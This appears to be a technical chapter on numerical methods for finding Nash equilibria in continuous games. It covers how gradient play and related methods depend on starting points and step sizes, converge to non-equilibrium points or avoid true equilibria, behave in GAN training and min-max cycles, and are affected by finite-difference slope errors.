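### Seven methods from the same starts

Vater and colleagues ran their seven methods on the Rosenbrock game from four common starting points. All seven use the game gradient. One is gradient play, and the others turn the gradient into a step in different ways:

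- The optimistic gradient method uses twice the current game gradient minus the previous one.
- The extragradient method takes a trial step and then moves from the original profile using the slopes at the trial point.
- Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) adds a correction based on the mixed derivatives, which describe how each player's slope changes with the other player's variable.
- Competitive gradient descent, in a simplified form, uses the same derivatives in a different correction.
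- The paper's low-rank version of SGA estimates the mixed derivatives from successive gradients. It appears twice, once with random initial estimates and once with exact ones.

Each method ran once from each start for 5,000 iterations with a step size of 0.001. Five methods always ended near either the equilibrium (x = 1) or the false point (x ≈ −0.995). In both cases y ended near 1, so the table gives only x.

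| Start (x, y) | Gradient play | SGA | Competitive | Low-rank, random estimates | Low-rank, exact estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.25, 1.25) | −0.995 | −0.995 | −0.995 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| (1.25, 1.25) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.75, −0.06) | −0.995 | −0.995 | −0.995 | 1 | −0.995 |
| (−1.65, 0.25) | 1 | −0.995 | 1 | 1 | −0.995 |

Of these 20 runs, 11 ended at the false point. This fraction does not estimate how often the methods fail in general, because two of the starting points were chosen to show the methods agreeing and two to show them disagreeing. The paper counts both end points as local equilibria, so by that standard all 20 runs succeeded.

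A calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the disagreements start with the first step. At (−1.65, 0.25), player 1's slope is about −1,637, so even with a step size of 0.001, gradient play moves x by about 1.64, to −0.013, while y stays near 0.25. This is just to the right of the local maximum of player 1's cost for that y, at x ≈ −0.020, so descent then moves x to 1.

SGA moves x to almost the same value, −0.013, but its correction also raises y from 0.25 to about 0.79. For y = 0.79, the local maximum is at x ≈ −0.006, so x is now to its left and the run goes to −0.995. The correction is meant to damp the circling that gradient play shows in some games, but here it moved the border between the basins past the current profile. More accurate derivatives did not help either. From both disputed starts, the low-rank method reached the equilibrium with random initial estimates and the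 false point with exact ones.

From (1.75, −0.06), the first step of gradient play takes x from 1.75 to −0.44, across zero. Very small steps could not cross zero, because player 1's slope at x = 0 is −2 whatever y is, so descent there always increases x, and a run that starts with a positive x keeps it positive. By calculation, a step size of 0.0002 is small enough. From the same start, the first step then takes x only to 1.31, and gradient play ends at the equilibrium.

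### Steps too large to converge

With a step size of 0.001, neither the optimistic nor the extragradient method approached a stationary point from any of the four starts. The optimistic method diverged when started at (1.75, −0.06) or (−1.65, 0.25) and stalled away from any stationary point from the other two starts. The extragradient method diverged when started at (1.75, −0.06) and settled into cycles from the other three starts.

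The extragradient method begins to diverge with its trial step. From (1.75, −0.06), the trial step lands at x ≈ −0.44, where player 1's slope has the opposite sign to the slope at the starting point. The method uses the trial point's slope to update x, so it moves uphill from 1.75 to 1.80. The slope is steeper there, so the next trial step lands at a more negative x, and the iterate's x keeps growing.

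The optimistic method has trouble close to the end points too. Near a minimum with curvature λ, one step of size η changes the distance d from the minimum according to

d_new = (1 − 2ηλ) · d + ηλ · d_previous.

This recursion shrinks to zero only if ηλ is below 2/3. Player 1's curvature is about 790 at x ≈ −0.995 and 802 at x = 1, so ηλ is about 0.8 at both points. The method therefore cannot converge to either point, however close it starts. Gradient play converges near both with the same step size, because it only requires ηλ < 2.

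Vater and colleagues repeated the experiment with a step size of 0.0002 and 25,000 iterations. All seven methods then converged to one of the two local equilibria from all four starts. They concluded that the step size, not the structure of the two methods, had caused the earlier failures. The smaller step takes five times as many iterations to cover the same distance, and it guarantees only convergence, since a run can still end at x ≈ −0.995.

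### Choosing between true equilibria

The starting point matters even when every possible end point is an equilibrium. In the game of two people in adjoining rooms, every profile with equal settings is an equilibrium. With α = 1/2, the iteration moves both settings to the average of their starting values in one round, so a run from 18 and 22 ends at 20 and 20, while a run from 10 and 12 ends at 11 and 11.

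*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) gives a similar example. Its two-player game has equilibria at (0, 0), (4, −4) and many other points where the two choices add up to zero. Only (0, 0) maximises the game's potential, a single function that captures how each player's own changes affect its payoff. But if player 1 starts at 4, the best-response iteration ends at (4, −4). The paper also proves that if the part of the payoff that the players share is differentiable, the game has only one equilibrium and the iteration converges to it from any starting point.

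The same thing can happen in mean field games, which describe a very large population by the share of players in each state. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) tests a game with five states and at least three equilibria, in which the population stays in state 1, 2 or 3. The runs started at random points near each equilibrium. Most reached an approximate equilibrium, with a normalised exploitability (a measure of what players could gain by deviating) below 0.001, but different starts could lead to different equilibria.

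A regret test cannot detect this dependence on the starting point, because regret is zero at all of these equilibria. Predicting what real players will do therefore requires another reason to expect one equilibrium over the others, such as knowledge of where the players began.

### How many random starts are enough

The obvious remedy is to run the program several times from random starts. Let p be the probability that one run ends at an equilibrium. If the starts are independent, the probability that m runs all miss is

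(1 − p)^m.

The probability that every run misses falls quickly with the number of runs when p is large. With p = 0.6, the proportion that Picheny and colleagues observed, four runs all miss with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. With p = 0.15, four runs all miss about 52% of the time.

The table gives the number of runs needed to reduce the probability of missing to 5% or less, and the total number of evaluations they would take at 200 to 1,000 per run.

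| p | Runs needed | Total evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 19 | 3,800–19,000 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 800–4,000 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 600–3,000 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 200–1,000 |

The full grid requires 961 evaluations. At p = 0.6, four runs use fewer evaluations than the grid only if they average 240 or fewer, which is close to the lowest figure in the experiment. The grid is coarse, with a spacing of 0.5 in each variable, but the game restricted to it has an equilibrium at (−4, 15), where player 1's loss is about 4.0 instead of 3.6. A single local run from there would reach the equilibrium of the original game. This advantage is limited to small problems, because an equally fine grid in four variables has more than 920,000 profiles.

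Five runs are also too few to estimate p well. With three successes in five, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 15% to 95%, so a user cannot tell from the observed 60% whether one run or nineteen would be enough. Thirty successes in fifty runs would narrow the interval to roughly 45% to 74%, but would take 10,000 to 50,000 evaluations, which is hard to justify for a game that a grid of 961 profiles nearly solves.

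p also depends on how the user draws the starting points. In the Rosenbrock game, gradient play with sufficiently small steps always reaches the equilibrium when x starts above zero, so drawing only positive x makes p equal to 1. But a user who knew to do that would already have a rough idea of where the equilibrium is. In Parr's problem, drawing x₁ only from the upper quarter of its range, above 6.25, would make p almost zero for the fixed-point iteration with a local solver.

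Repeated starts produce a list of candidates, and the user still has to recognise the equilibrium among them. Picking the run with the lowest costs works in ordinary minimisation but not in a game. In Parr's problem, player 1's cost is 1.0 at the false point (9.56, 3.31) and 3.6 at the equilibrium, so ranking the runs by player 1's cost would select the wrong one. Ranking by player 2's cost gives the right answer here, but the user cannot know in advance which player's cost to use. The user therefore needs to test, for each candidate, whether either player could gain by a larger change.

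Runs from different starting points can all end at the same false point, so their agreement is limited evidence of an equilibrium. If a false point attracts 90% of starts, five independent runs all end there 59% of the time. In the second test problem of Picheny and colleagues, four players steer a moving point towards different targets. The equilibrium was not known beforehand, and they assumed it was the profile where all their runs ended. That conclusion is sound, but the convexity of the costs supports it better than the agreement does. Each player's cost is the squared distance from the point to the player's target, plus a squared penalty on the size of the player's own variables. The point's position depends linearly on those variables, so the cost is convex in them and every stationary point is an equilibrium.

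Using the formula (1 − p)^m also requires p to be greater than zero. Some equilibria repel gradient steps from almost every direction, and no number of random starts is enough to find them.

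## Why gradient steps can be drawn to points that are not equilibria

Gradient play stops at any stationary point it reaches, but it normally converges only to those that attract nearby profiles. In the Rosenbrock game, these are the two local equilibria. In other games, the attracting points need not even be local equilibria. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, construct games in which gradient play converges to a point where a player's cost is at a maximum. They also show that it can fail to reach a true equilibrium from almost every starting point.

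### What the game Jacobian decides

With very small steps, gradient play nearly follows a smooth path along which the profile x changes at the rate −F(x), where F is the game gradient. Close to a stationary point x*, F is approximately linear:

F(x) ≈ J · (x − x*),

where J is the game Jacobian at x*. For two players with one variable each, J has the rows

(∂²f₁/∂x₁², ∂²f₁/∂x₁∂x₂) and (∂²f₂/∂x₁∂x₂, ∂²f₂/∂x₂²).

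A step of size η therefore multiplies the displacement from x* by I − ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of J describe what this does over many steps. If λ is an eigenvalue, each step multiplies the corresponding part of the displacement by 1 − ηλ. A complex pair of eigenvalues, p ± qi, means that the profile also rotates around x*. The displacement dies out if |1 − ηλ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue, which for λ = p + qi means

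η < 2p/(p² + q²).

A positive step size can satisfy this only if p is positive. So a stationary point attracts gradient play with small enough steps if every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, and it repels the iteration in some direction if any real part is negative.

In the Rosenbrock game, J has the rows (2 − 400y + 1200x², −400x) and (0, 2). The lower-left entry is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries. Both eigenvalues are positive at the false point x ≈ −0.995 and at the equilibrium, so both points attract gradient steps. At x ≈ −0.005 the first eigenvalue is negative, so the point repels them. Vater and colleagues do not call either local equilibrium "stable", but their definition is stricter than this eigenvalue test.

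Whether a point is an equilibrium depends only on the diagonal blocks of J, which hold each player's second derivatives in its own variables. The off-diagonal entries describe how one player's slope changes when another player moves, so they do not matter when a player deviates alone. In gradient play all players move at once, so the off-diagonal entries help determine the eigenvalues.

In ordinary minimisation this makes no difference, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues must have positive diagonal entries. The game Jacobian need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can all have positive real parts even when one player's cost curves downwards, making a diagonal entry negative.

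### Attracting points where a player does its worst

Mazumdar and colleagues build such a case from the costs

f₁ = (a/2)x₁² + bx₁x₂ and f₂ = (d/2)x₂² + cx₁x₂.

The Jacobian has rows (a, b) and (c, d) at every profile. If d is negative, (0, 0) is not even a local equilibrium, because player 2's cost is at a maximum there. But the eigenvalues have sum a + d and product ad − bc, so (0, 0) attracts gradient steps whenever the sum and product are both positive.

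Take a = 3, b = 2, c = −3 and d = −1. The costs are then

f₁ = 1.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and f₂ = −0.5x₂² − 3x₁x₂,

and the eigenvalues solve λ² − 2λ + 3 = 0, which gives 1 ± i√2. Gradient play converges to (0, 0) for any step size below 2/3. The table follows a run with η = 1/3.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Slope of player 2's cost in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
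| 3 | −0.37 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.21 |

Player 2 starts by moving away from zero, as expected near a maximum of its cost. But a positive x₂ leads player 1 to lower x₁, and once x₁ is negative enough, the slope of player 2's cost changes sign and player 2 turns back before it has gone far. The profile spirals into (0, 0), and its distance from that point shrinks by about 18% per step on average.

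Now suppose that both choices must lie between −1 and 1, limits that this run never reaches. At (0, 0) player 2 has a cost of 0 and could lower it to −0.5 by moving to either end of its range. A single global minimisation of player 2's cost would expose the point at once. Even local descent would do so if it started slightly away from x₂ = 0 and kept x₁ fixed, because it would run to one of the limits. (Without the limits, player 2's cost falls forever and its regret is infinite.)

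With the limits in place, this game has no pure equilibrium. If x₂ = 1, player 1's best response is −2/3, and player 2's best response to that is −1. Starting from x₂ = −1 gives the same responses with the signs reversed. Exact best responses would therefore keep cycling, whereas gradient play converges and its game gradient tends to zero.

Whether (0, 0) attracts gradient steps also depends on the players' step sizes. If player 2's step is more than three times player 1's, the relevant eigenvalues have negative real parts and (0, 0) repels gradient steps. Step sizes are not part of the definition of an equilibrium, so they cannot affect whether a point is one. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore describe such points as products of the algorithm that may have no relevance to the game.

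Their zero-sum construction works in the same way. Player 1 minimises

f = 1.5x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂²,

and player 2's cost is −f. The Jacobian has the rows (3, 3) and (−3, −1), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± i√5, so gradient play converges to (0, 0) for any step size below 1/3. With x₁ = 0, player 2's cost is −0.5x₂², which is again at its maximum. Between limits of −1 and 1, player 2's regret is 0.5, as before.

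### Equilibria that gradient play avoids

Gradient steps can also move away from a true Nash equilibrium, even when the costs are not unusual. If a and d are both positive in the general-sum costs above, each player's cost is convex in its own variable and (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium. But if ad is less than bc, the product of the eigenvalues is negative, so one is positive and the other negative. The equilibrium is then a saddle point of gradient play, which attracts in one direction and repels in another.

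One example is the game with costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, in which relaxation could not make best responses converge. Its Jacobian has rows (2, 3) and (3, 2) and eigenvalues 5 and −1. Each step multiplies the displacement along x = y by 1 − 5η and the displacement along x = −y by 1 + η. With step size η = 0.1, a run from (1, 1) converges to the equilibrium. A run from (1, 0.999) comes within about 0.002 of it after 11 steps, then moves away and is near (1, −1) after 80 steps.

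This matches Başar's condition for best responses. When each player has one variable, the slopes of the two best responses are −b/a and −c/d, so ad being less than bc means that the product of the slopes is greater than 1. Gradient play and relaxed best responses therefore avoid the same equilibria in these games.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the set of starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle of this kind has zero volume. The theorem requires every player's step size to be below 1/L, where L bounds the size of the game Jacobian over all profiles. In the example, L is 5, so the step sizes must be below 0.2.

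1. Steps this small make the update smooth and invertible, so no two profiles lead to the same next profile.
2. Near the saddle, the profiles that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, such as the line x = y in the example.
3. Every run that converges must eventually land on that surface. Tracing the surface back through any number of steps gives another set of zero volume, and so does combining all these sets.

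Gradient steps from a random start therefore miss the saddle with probability 1, even if the user draws the start from a tiny ball around the equilibrium. This means p is zero in the formula for repeated runs. The paper extends the result to noisy but unbiased gradients with shrinking steps, provided that the noise pushes in every direction.

Players can do better when gradient play misses an equilibrium. In the example, if x and y must lie between −1 and 1, gradient play ends at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) from almost every starting point. Both are equilibria, and each player's cost is −2 there, compared with 0 at the equilibrium that gradient play misses.

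In *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) study a game in which two players steer one number s, which becomes a·s + u₁ + u₂ in each period. Each player's cost grows with the size of s and of its own control u. When a is large enough, the game can have three equilibria. The middle one had the lowest total cost in their tests, but iterated best responses converge to one of the other two, where one player supplies most of the control.

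Suppose that a = 3, s starts at 1 and each player's cost per period is s² + u², without discounting. The paper's formulas then give each player a cost of about 3.2 at the middle equilibrium, for a total of 6.4. At either outer equilibrium, one player's cost is about 6.6 and the other's is about 1.4, for a total of 8.0. The product of the response slopes is about 1.1 at the middle equilibrium and 0.8 at the outer ones. The paper studies only best responses, but each player has a single variable, so gradient play avoids the middle equilibrium too.

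### How often this happens in linear-quadratic games

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, measured how common avoided equilibria are in a larger version of this steering problem. Two players control a state made up of two numbers, and each player chooses two gains, which set how strongly its control reacts to each number. Machine learning researchers call gradient play on such gains policy gradient.

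These games are useful for this purpose because, among gains that keep the system stable, a profile is stationary exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The paper proves this assuming that the random starting state varies in every direction. The games are not convex, but when the other players' gains are fixed, each player faces a standard control problem in which a zero gradient implies a global minimum.

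For each setting of the cost and control parameters, the authors drew 1,000 random matrices for the system's own motion. They computed an equilibrium of each game with a separate method based on control theory, then checked the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian there. The equilibrium was a saddle in 0% to about 25% of the games, depending on the setting. When player 2's control acted on only one of the two state variables, the rate was at least 5% for every cost setting tested.

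The percentages come from one small family of random games and do not estimate a rate for applied problems. The paper's account is also not fully consistent. It reports at least 5% saddles when player 2's influence on the other state number was zero, but none when that influence varied between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that includes zero.

The authors also ran gradient play on two of the games with a step size of 0.05, from starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. Both runs moved away from it and settled into cycles. The average profile along each cycle also differed from the equilibrium, so averaging the iterates would not have recovered it.

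The escape can be very slow. In one of these games, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 9.76, 0.54 and −0.01 ± 0.08i. With a step size of 0.05, the growing part of the displacement takes roughly a thousand steps or more to double, so a short run could look as if it had settled.

### Zero-sum and potential games

Classes of games differ in whether every stationary point that attracts gradient play is a local equilibrium, and in whether every local equilibrium attracts gradient play. The table gives Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry's results for small enough steps. Its last column covers equilibria at which every player's own second derivatives are positive.

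| Class of game | Is every attracting point a local equilibrium? | Does every such equilibrium attract? |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | No |
| Two-player zero-sum | No | Yes |
| Potential | Yes | No |

In a zero-sum game, the off-diagonal blocks of J are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the product vᵀJv for any displacement v. Only each player's second derivatives in their own variables remain. At an equilibrium of the kind in the table, these derivatives make the product positive for every nonzero v, so every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. The eigenvalues can also all have positive real parts at a point that is not an equilibrium, because the off-diagonal entries can compensate for a negative diagonal entry, as they do in the zero-sum construction.

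In a potential game, a single function φ has the same gradient in each player's variables as that player's cost. J is then the matrix of second derivatives of φ, so it is symmetric, and gradient play is gradient descent on φ. At an attracting point, the diagonal blocks of J must be positive, which makes the point a local equilibrium. Symmetry also rules out cycles when the steps are small.

The game with costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy is a potential game, with φ = x² + 3xy + y². Its equilibrium at (0, 0) is not a minimum of φ, since φ(0, 0) = 0 and φ(1, −1) = −1. Gradient descent on φ therefore moves away from the equilibrium.

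The guarantee for potential games covers only local equilibria, and the guarantee for zero-sum games covers only starting points near the equilibrium. More generally, *Agentic Markets* (2025) proves that the continuous-time version of gradient learning can fail to reach an equilibrium from some starting points, even when the equilibrium is unique and strict.

### Evidence from generative adversarial networks

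In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for points that attract gradient steps but are not equilibria in a large practical game, the training of generative adversarial networks. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial data, such as images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. Each network is a player with its own loss function, and the player's variables are the network's weights.

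In the paper's example, the generator has two variables and the discriminator has one. At the stationary point, the Jacobian has the rows (−1, 0, −1), (0, 2, −2) and (5, 4, 0). The −1 on the diagonal means that the generator could lower its cost by changing its first variable alone, so the point is not an equilibrium. But the eigenvalues, about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, all have positive real parts, so the point attracts gradient steps. When the generator moves in the direction that lowers its cost, the discriminator's response turns that direction into one that raises the cost. The paper compares this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays near the centre if the saddle turns fast enough.

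In the experiments, they trained networks on a simple artificial distribution, on handwritten digits and on small photographs, with two common loss functions. The main results come from variants of the extragradient method, because plain gradient descent was unstable on the artificial distribution. At the end of training, they computed the largest eigenvalues of the game Jacobian and of each player's own second-derivative matrix.

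The generator never reached a local minimum of its own cost. In every case, the second-derivative matrix of that cost had a clearly negative eigenvalue, so the generator was at a saddle point. On the photographs, the discriminator was also at a saddle point for one of the two cost choices.

The evidence that these points are not local equilibria is stronger than the evidence that they attract gradient steps. One clearly negative eigenvalue of the Hessian rules out a local minimum, but attraction requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have a positive real part, and the authors computed only the largest ones. Some of those had negative real parts, so not every end point was stable.

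Berard and colleagues do not regard the result as a failure of training. They question whether a good generator needs to be at a Nash equilibrium, since theirs performed well on the usual measures of quality. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, however, consider convergence to points that are not Nash equilibria undesirable in general, because at least one player would deviate in some direction if it were not using gradient descent.

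Which view is right depends on what the user wants from the computation. Someone training an image generator can judge the images directly, whether or not the point is an equilibrium. Someone computing an equilibrium to predict prices or set a network's power levels usually has no separate way to judge the result, and for that user the answer is wrong if any player could gain by moving.

### Attractors with no stationary point

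Gradient methods can fail to end at a stationary point, even when a game has many of them. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit. It constructs a zero-sum game with quadratic costs in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The game's stationary points are a closed loop of six edges and one isolated point.

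Suppose a continuous update rule leaves every stationary point where it is and brings all other profiles close to the set of stationary points within some fixed number of steps. The loop of stationary points is the edge of a disc inside the box of profiles. The rule would have to move this whole disc into a thin region around the loop without tearing the disc or moving its edge. This is impossible because the region has a hole in the middle.

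So no rule of this kind can make the whole set of stationary points a stable attractor from every starting point. The result covers gradient play with limits on the players' ranges, extragradient methods and momentum methods. It does not cover randomised methods or methods that converge to one selected stationary point, and it does not describe where runs that fail end up.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, describe where some of them go. In one of their examples, player 1 chooses x to minimise

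Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

and player 2 chooses y to maximise it, where ε is a small positive number. The only stationary point is (0, 0). It is not an equilibrium, because with x = 0 player 2 gains by any small move away from y = 0. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have real part −ε/2, so the point repels.

Runs that leave (0, 0) do not go far. In continuous time, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x + ε(y − y³). The squared distance r² from the origin therefore changes at the rate

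2ε(y² − y⁴).

For small ε the profile moves almost in a circle, and over one circuit y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3. The profile drifts towards that radius from either side, so runs end up circling at a distance of about 1.15, where no profile is stationary. The earlier circling game had an equilibrium that a smaller relaxation factor could reach, but this game has no pure equilibrium.

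Extragradient and optimistic methods can also be drawn to the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, with small, suitably shrinking steps, these methods converge with high probability to such an attractor when they start near it. Having the players take turns updating does not prevent this.

Some of the methods they tested escaped the cycle. Consensus optimisation, which adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, converged to (0, 0), and so did the widely used adaptive method Adam. But (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 is at its worst choice there, and this failure is harder to notice than a cycle.

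Another of their examples is meant to show a good solution that the algorithms cannot reach. Its objective is

Φ(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The stationary point near (0.08, 0.4), which the paper describes as desirable and stable, attracts nearby runs but is not an equilibrium. The second derivative of Φ in y at that point, calculated from the printed formula, is about 0.37, so the maximising player is at a local minimum. The paper also shows that an unstable cycle around the point keeps out runs that start farther away.

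Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether cycles of this kind occur in large applications. Their convergence result also covers a method that estimates slopes from values of Φ at randomly shifted profiles instead of computing derivatives. Such a method can end up on the same cycle as a method that uses exact gradients.

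## What finite differences cost and the errors they add

Most methods described so far need the players' slopes, but an engineering model often returns only costs. The program then estimates each slope from cost values at nearby profiles. For a variable x_j of player i, the forward difference is

[f_i(x_j + h) − f_i(x_j)] / h,

and the central difference is

[f_i(x_j + h) − f_i(x_j − h)] / (2h),

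where h is a small step and all the other variables stay fixed. These estimates take many evaluations, and their errors can stop a run at a profile that is not even stationary.

### Counting the evaluations

For a player with n variables, forward differences take n + 1 evaluations, one at the current profile and one for each variable. Central differences take 2n. The inner solver needs new slopes at each of its steps, and every player runs an inner solver in every round, so with forward differences the total is

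(n + 1) × inner steps × players × rounds.

With four players, two variables each, 10 inner steps and 30 rounds, this comes to 3 × 10 × 4 × 30 = 3,600 evaluations. Central differences would take 4,800. If the inner solver also tests step lengths, each extra trial per step adds 1,200 evaluations.

The players can share few of these runs. One run returns every player's cost at one profile, but each inner solver moves only its own player's variables, so after the first inner step the four solvers are at four different profiles. They can share only the run at the start of each round, which saves 90 of the 3,600 runs. In gradient play, all the players need slopes at the same profile, so one run there plus one for each of the eight variables gives the whole game gradient. A step therefore takes 9 runs instead of 12.

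The runs for one set of differences are independent, so a program can do them in parallel. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (Shi, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an often overlooked advantage. If one run takes a minute, 12 processors can finish the 3,600 evaluations in about 5 hours instead of 60.

### How accurate a difference can be

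Suppose the cost the model returns is off by at most e. The error may come from rounding or from randomness in a simulation. It can also come from an iterative solver inside the model that stops early, as Shi, Xie and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021).

Write φ for the exact cost as a function of one variable t, and let L bound the size of its second derivative. Taylor's theorem gives

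[φ(t + h) − φ(t)] / h = φ′(t) + (h/2) · φ″(s)

for some s between t and t + h, so even with exact costs the forward difference can miss the slope by up to Lh/2. The two cost values may also be off by e in opposite directions, which adds up to 2e/h. Together,

forward error ≤ Lh/2 + 2e/h.

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at h = 2√(e/L), where both terms equal √(Le) and the bound is 2√(Le).

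In the central difference, the second-derivative terms cancel. If M bounds the third derivative, then

central error ≤ Mh²/6 + e/h.

This is smallest at h = (3e/M)^(1/3), where it equals about 1.04 · M^(1/3) · e^(2/3). The table gives the best step sizes and their errors for L = M = 1.

| Error in a cost value, e | Best forward h | Forward error | Best central h | Central error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
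| 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻² | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The first row is roughly what a short formula achieves in double-precision arithmetic. In the second row, a gradient tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is meaningless because the errors are much larger. The true slope can be as large as 0.002 when the forward estimate is zero, and even central differences leave an uncertainty of 0.0001.

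A common default sets h to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for variables of ordinary size, which suits the first row. With e = 10⁻⁶, the error bound for that step is about 130. Shi and colleagues warn that such rules lead to inefficiency or failure when the costs are noisy.

Marchetti and Bonvin (2025), in *Interpolation-Based Gradient-Error Bounds for Use in Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions*, find that strict worst-case bounds such as these tend to be overly conservative. But the typical error can be of the same order. For random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, the bound on the root-mean-square forward-difference error is about 0.0012.

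Averaging r repeated runs reduces the standard deviation of random noise only by a factor of √r, and the smallest error a forward difference can achieve is proportional to the square root of that noise. Halving the slope error therefore takes 16 repeats of every run, or 8 with central differences. In one test problem, Picheny and colleagues reconstruct missing temperature data on the inner edge of a ring from measurements on the outer edge. They estimate that a fixed-point method would need about 5,000 runs even without noise. Repeating each run 16 times would raise that to 80,000.

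Slope errors do little harm in some games. If a player's cost has constant curvature L in its one variable and slope s at the current point, the player can lower its cost by at most s²/(2L) by moving. With s = 2√(Le), this reduction is 2e, which is no more than the noise in a comparison of two costs. The players' errors can still build up over the rounds. If the inner solver misses the combined response by up to r in every round, Li and Başar's bound allows the distance to the equilibrium to settle at up to r/(1 − q), which is 10r for q = 0.9.

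### Stops away from any stationary point

The errors matter more where the curvature varies. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, ask when an estimated gradient still reliably points downhill. They require its error to be at most a fraction θ of the true gradient's length, with θ below 1. For n variables, forward differences with the best h guarantee this only while the true gradient is longer than

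2√(nLe) / θ.

A descent method may stop making progress below that length, which is about 0.006 with two variables, L = 1, e = 10⁻⁶ and θ = 1/2.

On a plateau, the slope can be this small far from any minimum. One term of a test problem used by Shi and colleagues is (exp(t) − 1)², whose minimum is zero, at t = 0. At t = −8 the cost is 0.9993 and the slope is −0.00067. Suppose a player has this cost, e = 10⁻⁶, and the user sets h = 0.0014, the best value for the curvature at the minimum. The true cost then falls by about 10⁻⁶ over the step h, but noise can change the difference by twice that amount. The estimated slope may be zero or have the wrong sign, and the player may stay at −8 with a regret of almost 1. A step of h = 0.08 would reduce the error in the estimated slope to about 0.00005, which is small enough to detect the slope.

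The difference can also be exactly zero because the model's output changes in jumps. Suppose a program for the Rosenbrock game receives costs rounded to three decimals and uses h = 0.0001. At (0.161, 0), player 1 is at its best response. Player 2's slope is −2, but raising y by 0.0001 lowers its cost only from 1.7039 to 1.7037, and both values round to 1.704. The program estimates both players' slopes as zero and stops, although player 2 has a regret of 1. Rounding to three decimals gives e = 0.0005, and player 2's curvature is 2, so the best h is about 0.032. With that h, the estimate of player 2's slope is −1.97.

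Tightening the tolerance has no effect here because the estimated slope is already exactly zero. Random noise can also keep the program from stopping at an exact equilibrium. With e = 10⁻⁶ and h = 0.002, noise can move the estimated slope there by up to 0.001, so the program meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ only by chance and otherwise continues until it reaches its limit on rounds.

Bounds can also produce false zeros. When x_j is at its upper limit, x_j + h lies outside the player's range. If the program moves that point back to the limit, it compares the cost at x_j with itself, so the estimated slope is zero whatever the true slope is. In Parr's problem, a run with this flaw that starts at (10, 5) leaves player 1 at x₁ = 10 while player 2 descends to x₂ ≈ 0.83, where the run stops. Player 1's true slope there is about 9.5, so player 1 would gain by lowering x₁. Its regret is about 4.4.

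At an upper limit the program should use the backward difference, [f_i(x_j) − f_i(x_j − h)] / h, which has the same error bound as the forward one. For more accuracy, Shi and colleagues list a one-sided formula with three points, which at a lower limit reads

[−3f(t) + 4f(t + h) − f(t + 2h)] / (2h).

With e = 10⁻⁶ and M = 1, its best error is about 0.0003, which is three times that of the central difference but much smaller than that of the forward difference. The method takes two extra evaluations per variable, compared with one for the forward difference.

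### Choosing h when costs are noisy

The formula for the best h requires e and L, and a user rarely knows L, but a moderate mistake in h is tolerable. If h is c times its best value, the forward-difference error bound is multiplied by (c + 1/c)/2, so a step four times too large or too small roughly doubles the bound.

*OGF* (2025) presents a method for tuning simulations of unsteady flow and tests it on the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model. It reports convergence with finite-difference steps from a quarter of the reference value to four times that value. With a still smaller step, the parameter estimates became very noisy and one parameter had trouble converging.

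A large error in choosing h can ruin the slope estimate. Shi and colleagues give the example of the function (exp(t) − 1)² at t = −8, with much stronger noise, of standard deviation 0.1. The curvature there is only about 0.00067 in size, so their formula for random noise gives h ≈ 20.5. The second evaluation is therefore at t ≈ 12.5, where the function is enormous, and the estimated slope is about 3.8 billion instead of −0.00067. A descent method that checks its steps will shorten them to almost nothing, which Shi and colleagues treat as a warning that h needs attention. A fixed-point program that stops when the move is small would report convergence.

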